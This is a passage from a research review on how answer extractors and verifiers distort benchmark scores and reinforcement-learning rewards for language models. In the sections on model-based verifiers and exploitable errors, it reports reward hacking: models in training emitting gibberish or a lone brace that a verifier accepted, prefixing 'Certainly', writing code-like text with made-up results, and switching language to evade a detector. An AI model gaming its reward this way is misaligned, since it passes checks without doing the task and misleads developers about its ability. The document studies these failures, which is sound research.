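A language model used as a judge can do the extraction and the matching together by reading the reply and deciding whether its answer agrees with the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several such judges with fixed patterns and with a small judge that they trained for the purpose. Theirs has 210 million parameters and classifies text instead of writing it. The table shows how often each method's verdicts agreed with the labels, averaged over the tasks in each group:

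| Method | Multiple choice | Answers in a passage | Open-form maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed patterns | 88.8% | 73.0% | 87.3% |
| Patterns, then the small judge if they find nothing | 90.5% | 75.2% | 89.9% |
| Small trained judge | 97.7% | 89.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, no extra training | 55.3% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B, no extra training | 97.4% | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 66.5% | 44.2% | 61.3% |

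The small judge did about as well as Gemma-3 12B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters. Differences of a point or two mean little because the labels sometimes differ from human judgments. The small judge also had an advantage because the same model produced its training labels and the test labels. It still did well on tasks left out of its training, such as TruthfulQA, where it matched 98.6% of the labels.

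JudgeLM shows that size and special training aren't enough. It was trained to grade replies from 1 to 10, and any grade above 5 was counted as "correct".

Extracting answers with patterns takes almost no computation. Training the small judge took about 20 hours of GPU time, and it needed about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop chip. A large judge needs far more computation per answer. Letting the judges reason before their verdict used more computation without improving accuracy.

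If the patterns find nothing in 20% of outputs, calling a judge only for those outputs cuts the number of judge calls to a fifth. But on multiple choice, this recovered only 1.7 points of the 8.9-point gap between the patterns and the small judge. Most of the errors occur in replies where the patterns do find something, so those replies never go to the judge.

Judges can also make large errors. Jo and colleagues used several models to grade answers to TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Qwen3-32B's answers scored 3.1% when graded by Qwen3-32B itself, 49.5% when graded by Qwen3-14B, and 93.9% when graded by R1-Llama-8B. The team attributes the extremes to biases towards rejecting or accepting answers. But the gap between the two Qwen3 judges is so large that a fault in the setup, such as a program that misread the larger model's verdicts, seems at least as likely.

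A carefully tested judge can be much more reliable. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 graded all the outputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded most of them again. The two agreed on 99.6% of about 437,500 verdicts, and no model's average score differed by more than 0.22 points. The largest difference was for GPT-5.4, which was also under test and scored higher when it graded itself. People reviewed 120 cases chosen for their difficulty and found seven errors. In some, the judge credited an answer that the model never committed to, and in others it missed an answer among stray text.

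### From 0.3% to 80.0% on the same outputs

The largest effect of extraction in the audit comes from RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Its released code calculates three scores from the same replies, with none designated as the main one. Exact match requires the reply to be only the correct letter, prefix match requires it to start with the correct letter, and pattern search looks for a letter within the text.

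| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged-8B | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged usually gave the right letter and then continued in prose, so its exact-match score mainly reflects how rarely it stopped after the letter. Foundation-Sec scores 68 points higher than RedSage-Qwen3 on exact match but 7 points lower on prefix match. For five of the ten models in the audit, however, exact and prefix match differed by less than a point. A developer who tested an extractor only on GPT-5.4 would not have noticed a problem.

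Another benchmark, CTI-Bench, requires models to put a code for the severity of a software vulnerability on the last line. Its extractor takes the last such code anywhere in the reply. Berriche and colleagues compared this with a rule that reads only the last line. The two methods gave different results on 30.4% of the outputs in which at least one of them found a code, and on 96.5% of such outputs from Primus-Merged. In one example, the model gave the correct code and then wrote unrelated text.

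An extractor can find answers where the model gave none. The SecEval benchmark limits replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests failed, and the benchmark's program saved the error messages as if they were replies. It then searched them for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

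When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with consistent settings and one judge, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The team also separated the effect of extraction from that of prompts and generation settings, and found that prompts and settings changed the ranking more than extraction did on five of the eight benchmarks.

### Should an unreadable answer count as wrong?

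The audit also shows that leaving out unreadable answers can inflate a score. On a CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to only 2 of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its reported score was 100% because the benchmark excludes unreadable answers. Counting them as wrong would give 0.2%. Excluding them can reward a model for answering only a few easy questions, and two models' scores may cover different questions. Counting unreadable answers as wrong also makes practical sense, because a program that has to extract the answer can't use them.

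The opposing argument is that a test of knowledge should measure knowledge. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues consider format-following important but don't think it should affect scores for other abilities. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test format-following. The benchmark itself can also cause unreadable answers. CyberMetric's prompt asked for replies in the form "ANSWER: X", with X standing for a letter. Foundation-Sec gave empty responses to 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%. With the placeholder removed and the other settings standardised, it scored 85.2%.

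Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe another convention for multiple-choice tests, which is to pick a random option when the extractor finds no answer. With four options, this gives unreadable answers 25% credit on average. For the two hypothetical models from the start of the report, and under the same assumption of independence, a random pick puts Y just ahead of X:

| Treatment of unreadable answers | X: solves 80%, readable 98% | Y: solves 85%, readable 90% |
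| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as wrong | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| Pick one of four options at random | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| Exclude | 80.0% | 85.0% |

A random pick gives credit even to an empty reply, so it seems the hardest of the three to defend. Nowak and colleagues use a different method. They replace the letters with identical dashes, ask the model to write out its chosen option, and select the option closest in meaning to what it wrote. This prevents mix-ups between letters, and in their tests, moving the correct option produced about a third as much variance in accuracy as before. But some option is always the closest, even if the reply contains no answer, so this method can also hide missing answers.

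The two main positions are easier to reconcile if the scorer first makes a serious attempt to read each reply. Berriche and colleagues told their judge to ignore superficial differences in format but not to infer or repair an answer. They then counted every reply without an answer as wrong. They would have excluded a question only if the judge had failed, which never happened. This approach seems the best default for comparing models' knowledge, but the strict score is still more relevant for a pipeline with a strict parser.

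### What a benchmark report should disclose

Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in the documentation of each of their eight benchmarks. For 44 of the 72 combinations, the documentation either left the setting out or conflicted with the released code. They recommend that benchmarks publish the following for each task:

- the exact prompt and chat template
- the generation settings, including the token limit and any text that stops generation early
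- the extractor's code, or the judge's name, prompt and settings
- the treatment of unreadable answers, and which questions the score covers

They also recommend saving the raw outputs, so that other researchers can apply a different extractor without running the models again.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to report extraction in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They compared models' scores in chatbot apps with their scores through developer interfaces, and found that accuracy was 3.4 points lower in the apps on average. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, they extracted answers using patterns, with a language model as a backup. They report an overall extraction rate of 99.9%, so missing answers can't explain the gap. They also checked 1,280 items by hand and agreed with the automatic result on 98.7%.

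For most benchmarks, though, the manual check covered only items that the program had marked wrong or unreadable. It would have caught correct answers that the program rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. Manually checking a random sample of accepted answers would show roughly how many were wrong.

Reporting scores under a second extractor would also help. If changing the extractor moves the scores by more than the difference between two models, the scores aren't enough to determine which model is better. Comparisons of a model before and after training need the same check, because training can teach a model to put its answers where the extractor searches for them.

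## How answer checkers distort training rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the verifier's verdicts, so a wrong verdict changes the model itself, whereas on a benchmark it changes only a score. A verifier that rejects some correct answers can slow training or push the model towards a particular way of writing, depending on which answers it rejects.

### From an extracted answer to a reward

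After an extractor finds the answer, a rule-based verifier usually takes four steps. It normalises the text, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs. It parses the text into a mathematical object, so that "1/2" becomes a number instead of three characters. It compares this object with the reference answer, then returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

The simplest verifiers compare strings without parsing them, so they reject "1/2" when the reference is "0.5". To avoid this, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, recommends a dedicated library such as Hugging Face's Math-Verify. According to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify*, a summary of the software, the library extracts an answer, converts it with the algebra program SymPy and compares it with the reference. The order of the two answers matters, according to the documentation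 copied on Ecosyste.ms, so swapping them may change the verdict. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes using the library to rescore all 3,751 models ever submitted to the company's public ranking.

A verifier can also crash or time out while parsing an answer. If the training software records this as a reward of 0, a correct answer loses its reward without being compared with the reference answer.

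### Random errors weaken the signal

Let *a* be the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and *b* the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong answer earns a. The difference between them is

**(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b**

With a perfect verifier, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers is 1. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of correct ones, the difference is 0.85. The formula describes the whole effect only if errors are random, meaning that all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted.

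In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) built a theory of training around this quantity. If it is positive, the model should learn, but more slowly the closer the quantity is to zero. At zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero, training favours wrong answers. When the team added artificial errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model on Python problems, the model's accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted.

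Most of the training runs in this area use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model attempts each question several times, and the software gives each attempt an advantage:

**advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Updates make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets the effect of the verifier's random errors. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a question are correct, and the verifier rejects a random half of those but accepts no wrong answers. The difference in average reward between correct and wrong attempts falls from 1 to 0.5, but the standard deviation also falls, from 0.30 to 0.22. After the division, the difference is 2.3 instead of 3.3, or about 69% as large.

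That calculation assumes large groups. In a group of eight, the chance that no attempt earns a reward rises from 43% to 66%. When this happens, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

### Eight attempts at one question

Errors that depend on an answer's format affect training differently. Suppose a model attempts the egg problem eight times and gets the right answer, 91, in four of them. The verifier checks only boxed answers, and only two of the four correct answers are boxed. Those two attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, so the group average is 0.25.

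| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus average | The same with a perfect verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 correct and boxed | 1 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| 2 correct but not boxed | 0 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The correct answers without a box get the same negative signal as the wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all the numbers larger but doesn't change their signs.

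A verifier that randomly missed half of the correct answers could produce the same rewards in a single group. But over many such groups, correct attempts would get +0.75 half the time and −0.25 the other half, averaging +0.25. With the box-only verifier, a correct answer in prose gets −0.25 every time, so training favours boxes even if the developer meant to reward only correctness.

The lasting harm depends on whether the model can learn to avoid the format that the verifier rejects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, using verifiers with deliberate faults. One verifier rejected every correct answer that contained a common LaTeX marker for displayed equations. The models learned more slowly at first, but they stopped using the marker and ended up about as accurate as models trained with a perfect verifier.

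Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English. Both models got better at arithmetic, though a developer would probably not want either behavior.

A model can't avoid the problem this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of question. Egashira and colleagues note that the model then gets no useful signal for those questions, however it writes its answers.

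### An audit of four verifiers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured which correct answers verifiers reject. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative, so the results didn't need hand labeling. Other rewrites made the answers wrong, to test for false positives. In total, Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers.

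| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | No verdict | Changes to whitespace or punctuation not accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Cascade of string, number and algebra checks | 87.3% | 12.7% | 4.4% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% | 37.2% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% | 50.0% |

The two Math-Verify settings gave different results for 49.9% of the rewrites, so naming the library isn't enough to describe a training reward. The cascade failed to parse about one in eight equivalent answers, but it never rejected one that it parsed.

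Changes to whitespace or punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. That share partly reflects the audit's design, because about half of the rewrites it used for this verifier made such changes. But the verifier failed on 37.2% of those rewrites and only about 3% of the others, so it does have a specific weakness with whitespace and punctuation. Cleaning up the text before parsing might largely fix it.

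The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, which is the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. The average false-positive rate for answers that were off by one was 16.0%, but the cascade rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or higher.

The audit doesn't show how often these errors occur in practice. Models don't add stray full stops to half of their answers, and Xin ran no training experiments. The range of acceptance rates also depends on 2,000 synthetic reference answers. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the cascade slightly overtakes the string normaliser.

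Real outputs can produce much smaller differences. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin scored about 200,000 maths outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, in groups of eight, with four simple rule-based verifiers. The average reward was 0.247 with exact string matching and 0.263 with the most flexible rules. Switching between any two verifiers changed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. The audit used a different set of four verifiers, and flexible rules can still miss correct answers, but the result is a reason to doubt that the audit's percentages are typical error rates.

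The same study found that verifier errors cluster within groups of attempts at the same question, with a correlation of 0.53. By a standard statistical adjustment, a group of eight attempts then contains only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin acknowledges that some of the clustering may come from the question's difficulty, which is the same for all eight attempts.

### How many correct answers go unrewarded

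*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error rates of three popular rule-based verifiers on models' answers to questions from four maths training datasets, using GPT-4o's judgments as labels. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but the verifiers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average and 78% on the hardest dataset. The verifiers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve questions whose answers are harder to match.

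Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *TinyV*. They collected 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong and had two language models recheck them. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't the false-negative rate *b*, which is a share of correct answers. The team generated four answers for each of about 250,000 problems, or roughly a million in all. If the verifier accepted nearly all of the answers it didn't mark wrong, *b* was about 10%, close to the estimate by Huang and colleagues.

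The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting came second, and differences in notation came third, such as an answer written as an interval when the reference uses an inequality. These causes are harder to fix than a trailing full stop.

Xu and colleagues also measured false negatives during GRPO training on 5,000 difficult questions. Up to about 20% of all attempts were correct but unrewarded. Early in training, the verifier found no correct attempt for 50% of questions, while the language models found none for 35%. About 15% of the questions therefore gave the model no signal, even though it had solved each at least once.

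Their remedy, TinyV, is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks any answer the rules reject. It added about 6% to training time. Across four benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 51.8% to 54.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 57.2% to 60.0%.

Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, which the team built from 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The training questions had also already produced false negatives. Correcting false negatives therefore seems to help mainly with the kinds of answers the rules fail to recognise, and much less with mathematics in general.

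### Letting a model decide

A language model can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer without a rule for it. Huang and colleagues tested this with a hybrid verifier similar to TinyV, in which a model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks when trained with the hybrid and 55.0% when trained with rules alone, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer.

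Fine-tuning made the model-based verifier more accurate. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its acceptances were more often right. But after about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the answers declined. The model in training had learned to give answers that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. Because of this reward hacking, the verifier with better test results produced a worse model.

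Testing a verifier with nonsense answers doesn't reliably predict whether models will exploit it during training. The fine-tuned verifier accepted meaningless symbols in 29.5% of tests. The original version accepted them in 23.6%, yet no model exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their models weren't strong enough to find the weakness. xVerify-3B, a verifier that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, almost never accepted nonsense, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

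Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared several kinds of verifier on 750 answers to the HardVerify-Math questions. The last column here applies the formula for random errors to their results:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected (b) | Wrong answers accepted (a) | 1 − a − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String matching | 89.9% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Math-Verify, called directly | 61.4% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
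| Math-Verify, as set up in the training library verl | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 50.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 3 or more | 15.8% | 33.5% | 0.51 |

A reward model gives each answer a score instead of marking it right or wrong. According to the formula, this reward model gives a stronger signal than calling Math-Verify directly. But the formula assumes that errors are random, and a model in training may learn which wrong answers get high scores.

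Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, combines the two kinds of verifier. The rules determine whether an answer's reward falls in a high or low range, and the reward model ranks answers within each range. In the egg example, this could place the correct answers without a box above the wrong ones but below the boxed ones. On hard-to-check questions, a small Qwen model scored 66.3% with HERO, 57.1% with rules alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone.

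### Errors that a model can exploit

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to avoid or trigger only the systematic errors.

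Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. The formula gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 for this case, which is still positive. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

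Systematic false positives are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues also trained models with verifiers that accepted any output containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the word and on whether outputs containing it tended to be right.

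A verifier that accepted near misses also stopped the model from improving. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting almost every answer. That experiment used a tolerance of at least 10%, though, so the result may not apply to the cascade in Xin's audit, because a model usually has to do most of the calculation correctly to get within 0.01% of the right answer.

By this classification, a verifier that rejects correct answers because of their format is one of the less dangerous kinds, but Gupta and Joshi note that such errors slow early learning and can lower final accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes up for this. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors affect only the speed of learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction on GSM8K with two small Qwen models and found that the accuracy loss persisted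 even with many more attempts per question. Gupta and Joshi note that real training runs have a fixed length and often penalise drifting from the original model, either of which can turn a delay into a permanent loss.

Developers who know a verifier's error rates can also adjust the training updates to compensate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that this improved maths scores by up to 6.7 points. Such corrections assume that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, which is false when the verifier rejects a particular format. Nobody has tested them against errors that a model can exploit.

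The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the reward. Huang and colleagues detected their fine-tuned verifier's failure by having GPT-4o score a sample of answers at each checkpoint, whereas the training reward alone looked like a sudden improvement.

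## What rewarding the format teaches a model

A verifier that checks only boxed answers unintentionally rewards format, and many developers also reward it deliberately. In both cases, a benchmark score can rise because the model solves more problems, finishes more of its answers, or puts them where the extractor can find them.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential training method that rewarded both correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate. The prompt template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons inside think tags and then answers inside answer tags. The team left out advice about how to reason to see what the model would develop without it.

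The model wrote 16 outputs for each question. An output earned an accuracy reward if a program found the right answer, which for maths had to be in a specified form such as a box. It earned a format reward if the reasoning was inside think tags. The team added the two rewards with equal weight. If each is worth 1, and the program can find an answer whether or not the think tags are there, the totals are:

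| Output | Accuracy | Format | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with think tags | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, without think tags | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, with think tags | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, without think tags | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct answer without tags earns the same reward as a wrong answer with them. Even so, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it came to reason at much greater length, which a reward for tags wouldn't explain. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so once every attempt has the tags, the format reward cancels out and only correctness matters.

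### When format outweighs correctness

Rewarding format as much as correctness is most dangerous early in training and on hard questions. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two correct answers without tags and six wrong answers with them. If correctness and format each earn a reward of 1, all eight attempts score the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the two correct answers. If format earns 0.1 instead, the correct attempts get 1 and the wrong ones get 0.1, so training favours the correct ones.

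A smaller weight on the format reward doesn't help if every attempt is wrong. Suppose four of the eight wrong attempts have tags. At a weight of 1, the average reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. At a weight of 0.1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the update pushes the model towards tags as strongly as it would push towards correctness if half the attempts were right.

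A format reward can also make guessing pay. If a way of working gives a correct answer with probability p and the right format with probability f, and the format reward has weight w, the average reward is

**average reward = p + w × f**

Suppose a careful search gets 30% of questions right but ends in the right format only 60% of the time, while a quick guess gets 10% right and always has the right format. If a correct answer and the right format are worth one point each, the search averages 0.9 points and the guess 1.1. The search scores higher only if the format is worth less than half as much as a correct answer.

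*FrameThinker* (2025), which trains models to choose which frames of a long video to examine, reports a case where the model made safe guesses in the right format instead of exploring the video. In *MEM1* (2025), which trains agents to carry a compact memory through long tasks, the agent scored much lower with a format reward (0.466) than without one (0.709).

Developers sometimes accept lower performance to make a model's reasoning more readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when DeepSeek trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

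Besides shrinking the format reward, a developer can gate it, so that an output earns format credit only if its answer is correct. In the example above, for any format weight up to 1, the guess then earns at most 0.2 and the search at least 0.3. Groups in which every attempt is wrong then give no signal about format.

The simplest option is to drop the format reward, since a verifier that accepts only boxed answers already rewards the box whenever the answer is right. Dropping the format reward and gating it both depend on the model sometimes producing a correct answer in the right format by chance. If it never does, it gets no reward, as probably happened with the JSON rule in Yakovleva and colleagues' experiments. A small format reward early in training could get such a model started.

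### Rewarding format alone

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, measured how far a format reward goes without any reward for correctness. Their main finding was that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem, repeated many times, worked about as well as training it on 1,209 problems. To find out whether the model was only learning a format, they also trained it with a reward of 1 whenever the verifier could parse an answer, right or wrong. These are the results with the full set of problems:

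| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward only | Accuracy reward only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 45.9% | 50.6% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 17.6% | 32.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 17.6% | 28.7% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, the format reward alone produced a gain of 29 points, about 77% of the 37.6 points gained with the accuracy reward. On AIME 2024, which is much harder, it produced less than a sixth of the accuracy reward's gain. The gap on MATH-500 was similar when the model trained on a single problem, with scores of 72.8% for the accuracy reward and 65.4% for the format reward.

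The accuracy reward also taught the format better than the format reward did. The share of MATH-500 outputs with a box rose from 60% to 100% with the accuracy reward and to 94% with the format reward. A separate format reward was unnecessary, at least for this model.

Wang and colleagues found that the model learned more than how to box answers it already knew. They had another model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. QwQ-32B counted 35.8% of the responses from before training as correct, almost the same as the 36.0% from the usual scoring program, so there were hardly any correct answers outside the boxes.

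The model probably never wrote many of the missing answers. About 40% of the untrained model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, which can prevent a model from reaching a final answer. A reward for any readable answer teaches the model to stop repeating itself and finish. It then gives more correct answers, without necessarily getting better at mathematics.

The timing supports a mixture of the two. During training on the single problem, the share of outputs with a box rose from 59.6% to 97.4% in the first 60 steps, and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. Over the next 1,800 steps, the box share fell to 94.2% while accuracy rose to 74.0%. More frequent boxing can't explain that later gain in accuracy, though it is only about a tenth of the total gain.

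The choice of problem mattered too. The best-known one, about the pressure of wind on a sail, ends with calculating the cube root of 2,048. When the team trained the model on the cube root alone, it averaged 30.0% over the six benchmarks, barely above the 28.7% from the format reward. When they trained it on the full problem, it averaged 35.0%.

### Random rewards and the argument over why they work

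Like a format reward, other rewards that ignore correctness may also have a large effect. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| An output earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| its answer is correct | +29.1 points |
| its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 points |
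| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| a random draw comes up, with a 50% chance | +21.4 points |
| it contains any non-empty box | +13.8 points |

Random rewards, which don't depend on the model's answer, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Spurious rewards also helped other Qwen2.5 models, but they almost never helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

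One explanation for a model's apparent gains from training is that it learns the format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen base models do much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it, because they had not been trained on it. They argue that most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain comes from getting used to the template, since training mostly raises its accuracy to what it already was without the template.

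Wang and colleagues added the sail problem and a solution the model had written itself to the prompt, with no training. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, more than the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached by training on random rewards. The two teams' test settings may differ, but one worked example in the prompt can evidently raise the score as much as that training. In an essay on reinforcement learning claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat an untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

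Learning to use a box can't be the whole explanation, though, because the random reward raised accuracy by 7.6 points more than the reward for boxes did.

Wu and colleagues think the main cause is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems and their solutions in its original training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

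That is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500. To test whether memorisation explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new five-step and ten-step arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's results. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which the team attributes to the model learning the format. These gains mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

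However, random rewards might fail on the new problems for reasons unrelated to memory. Unlike those in MATH-500, these problems are long calculations with decimal answers, and the team replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with one that depends on how close an answer is. Shao and colleagues tested models on AIME 2025, which consists of ordinary competition problems written after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while the random reward had added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. These figures are noisy because each competition has only 30 problems, but they fit the contamination explanation.

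Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, that training strengthens useful habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It answered correctly in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. After training on random rewards, it used code in over 90% of its responses.

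Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only a model that does it well.

When the team rewarded a boxed answer only if the response contained no Python, the reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of the apparent benefit of rewarding boxed answers may therefore have come from the model writing more code. But the restriction also pushed the model away from writing code, which was its more accurate way of working, and that loss could have hidden a real benefit from the boxes.

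A random reward can push a model in a particular direction even though its advantages average zero, which neither habits nor memory explains. Shao and colleagues trace the direction to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability, here to within 20% of its previous value. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68 and an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. When the probability falls below the lower limit, clipping leaves a net push back up. No downward push offsets it, because the probability can never exceed the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, so the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. Over many updates, this makes the model more likely to do what it was already likely to do.

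When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs got better and others got worse. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they give clipping as the main explanation for the improvement from random rewards.

Clipping can strengthen a memorised answer as easily as a habit of writing code, so it doesn't show which matters more. The two may also be hard to separate, because the solutions that Qwen memorised could include code. It is less clear how clipping could teach a format. Wu and colleagues suggest that random rewards let the model recall memorised answers once it has learned the format. But they also say that clipping mainly strengthens likely tokens, and that the format starts out with a low probability.

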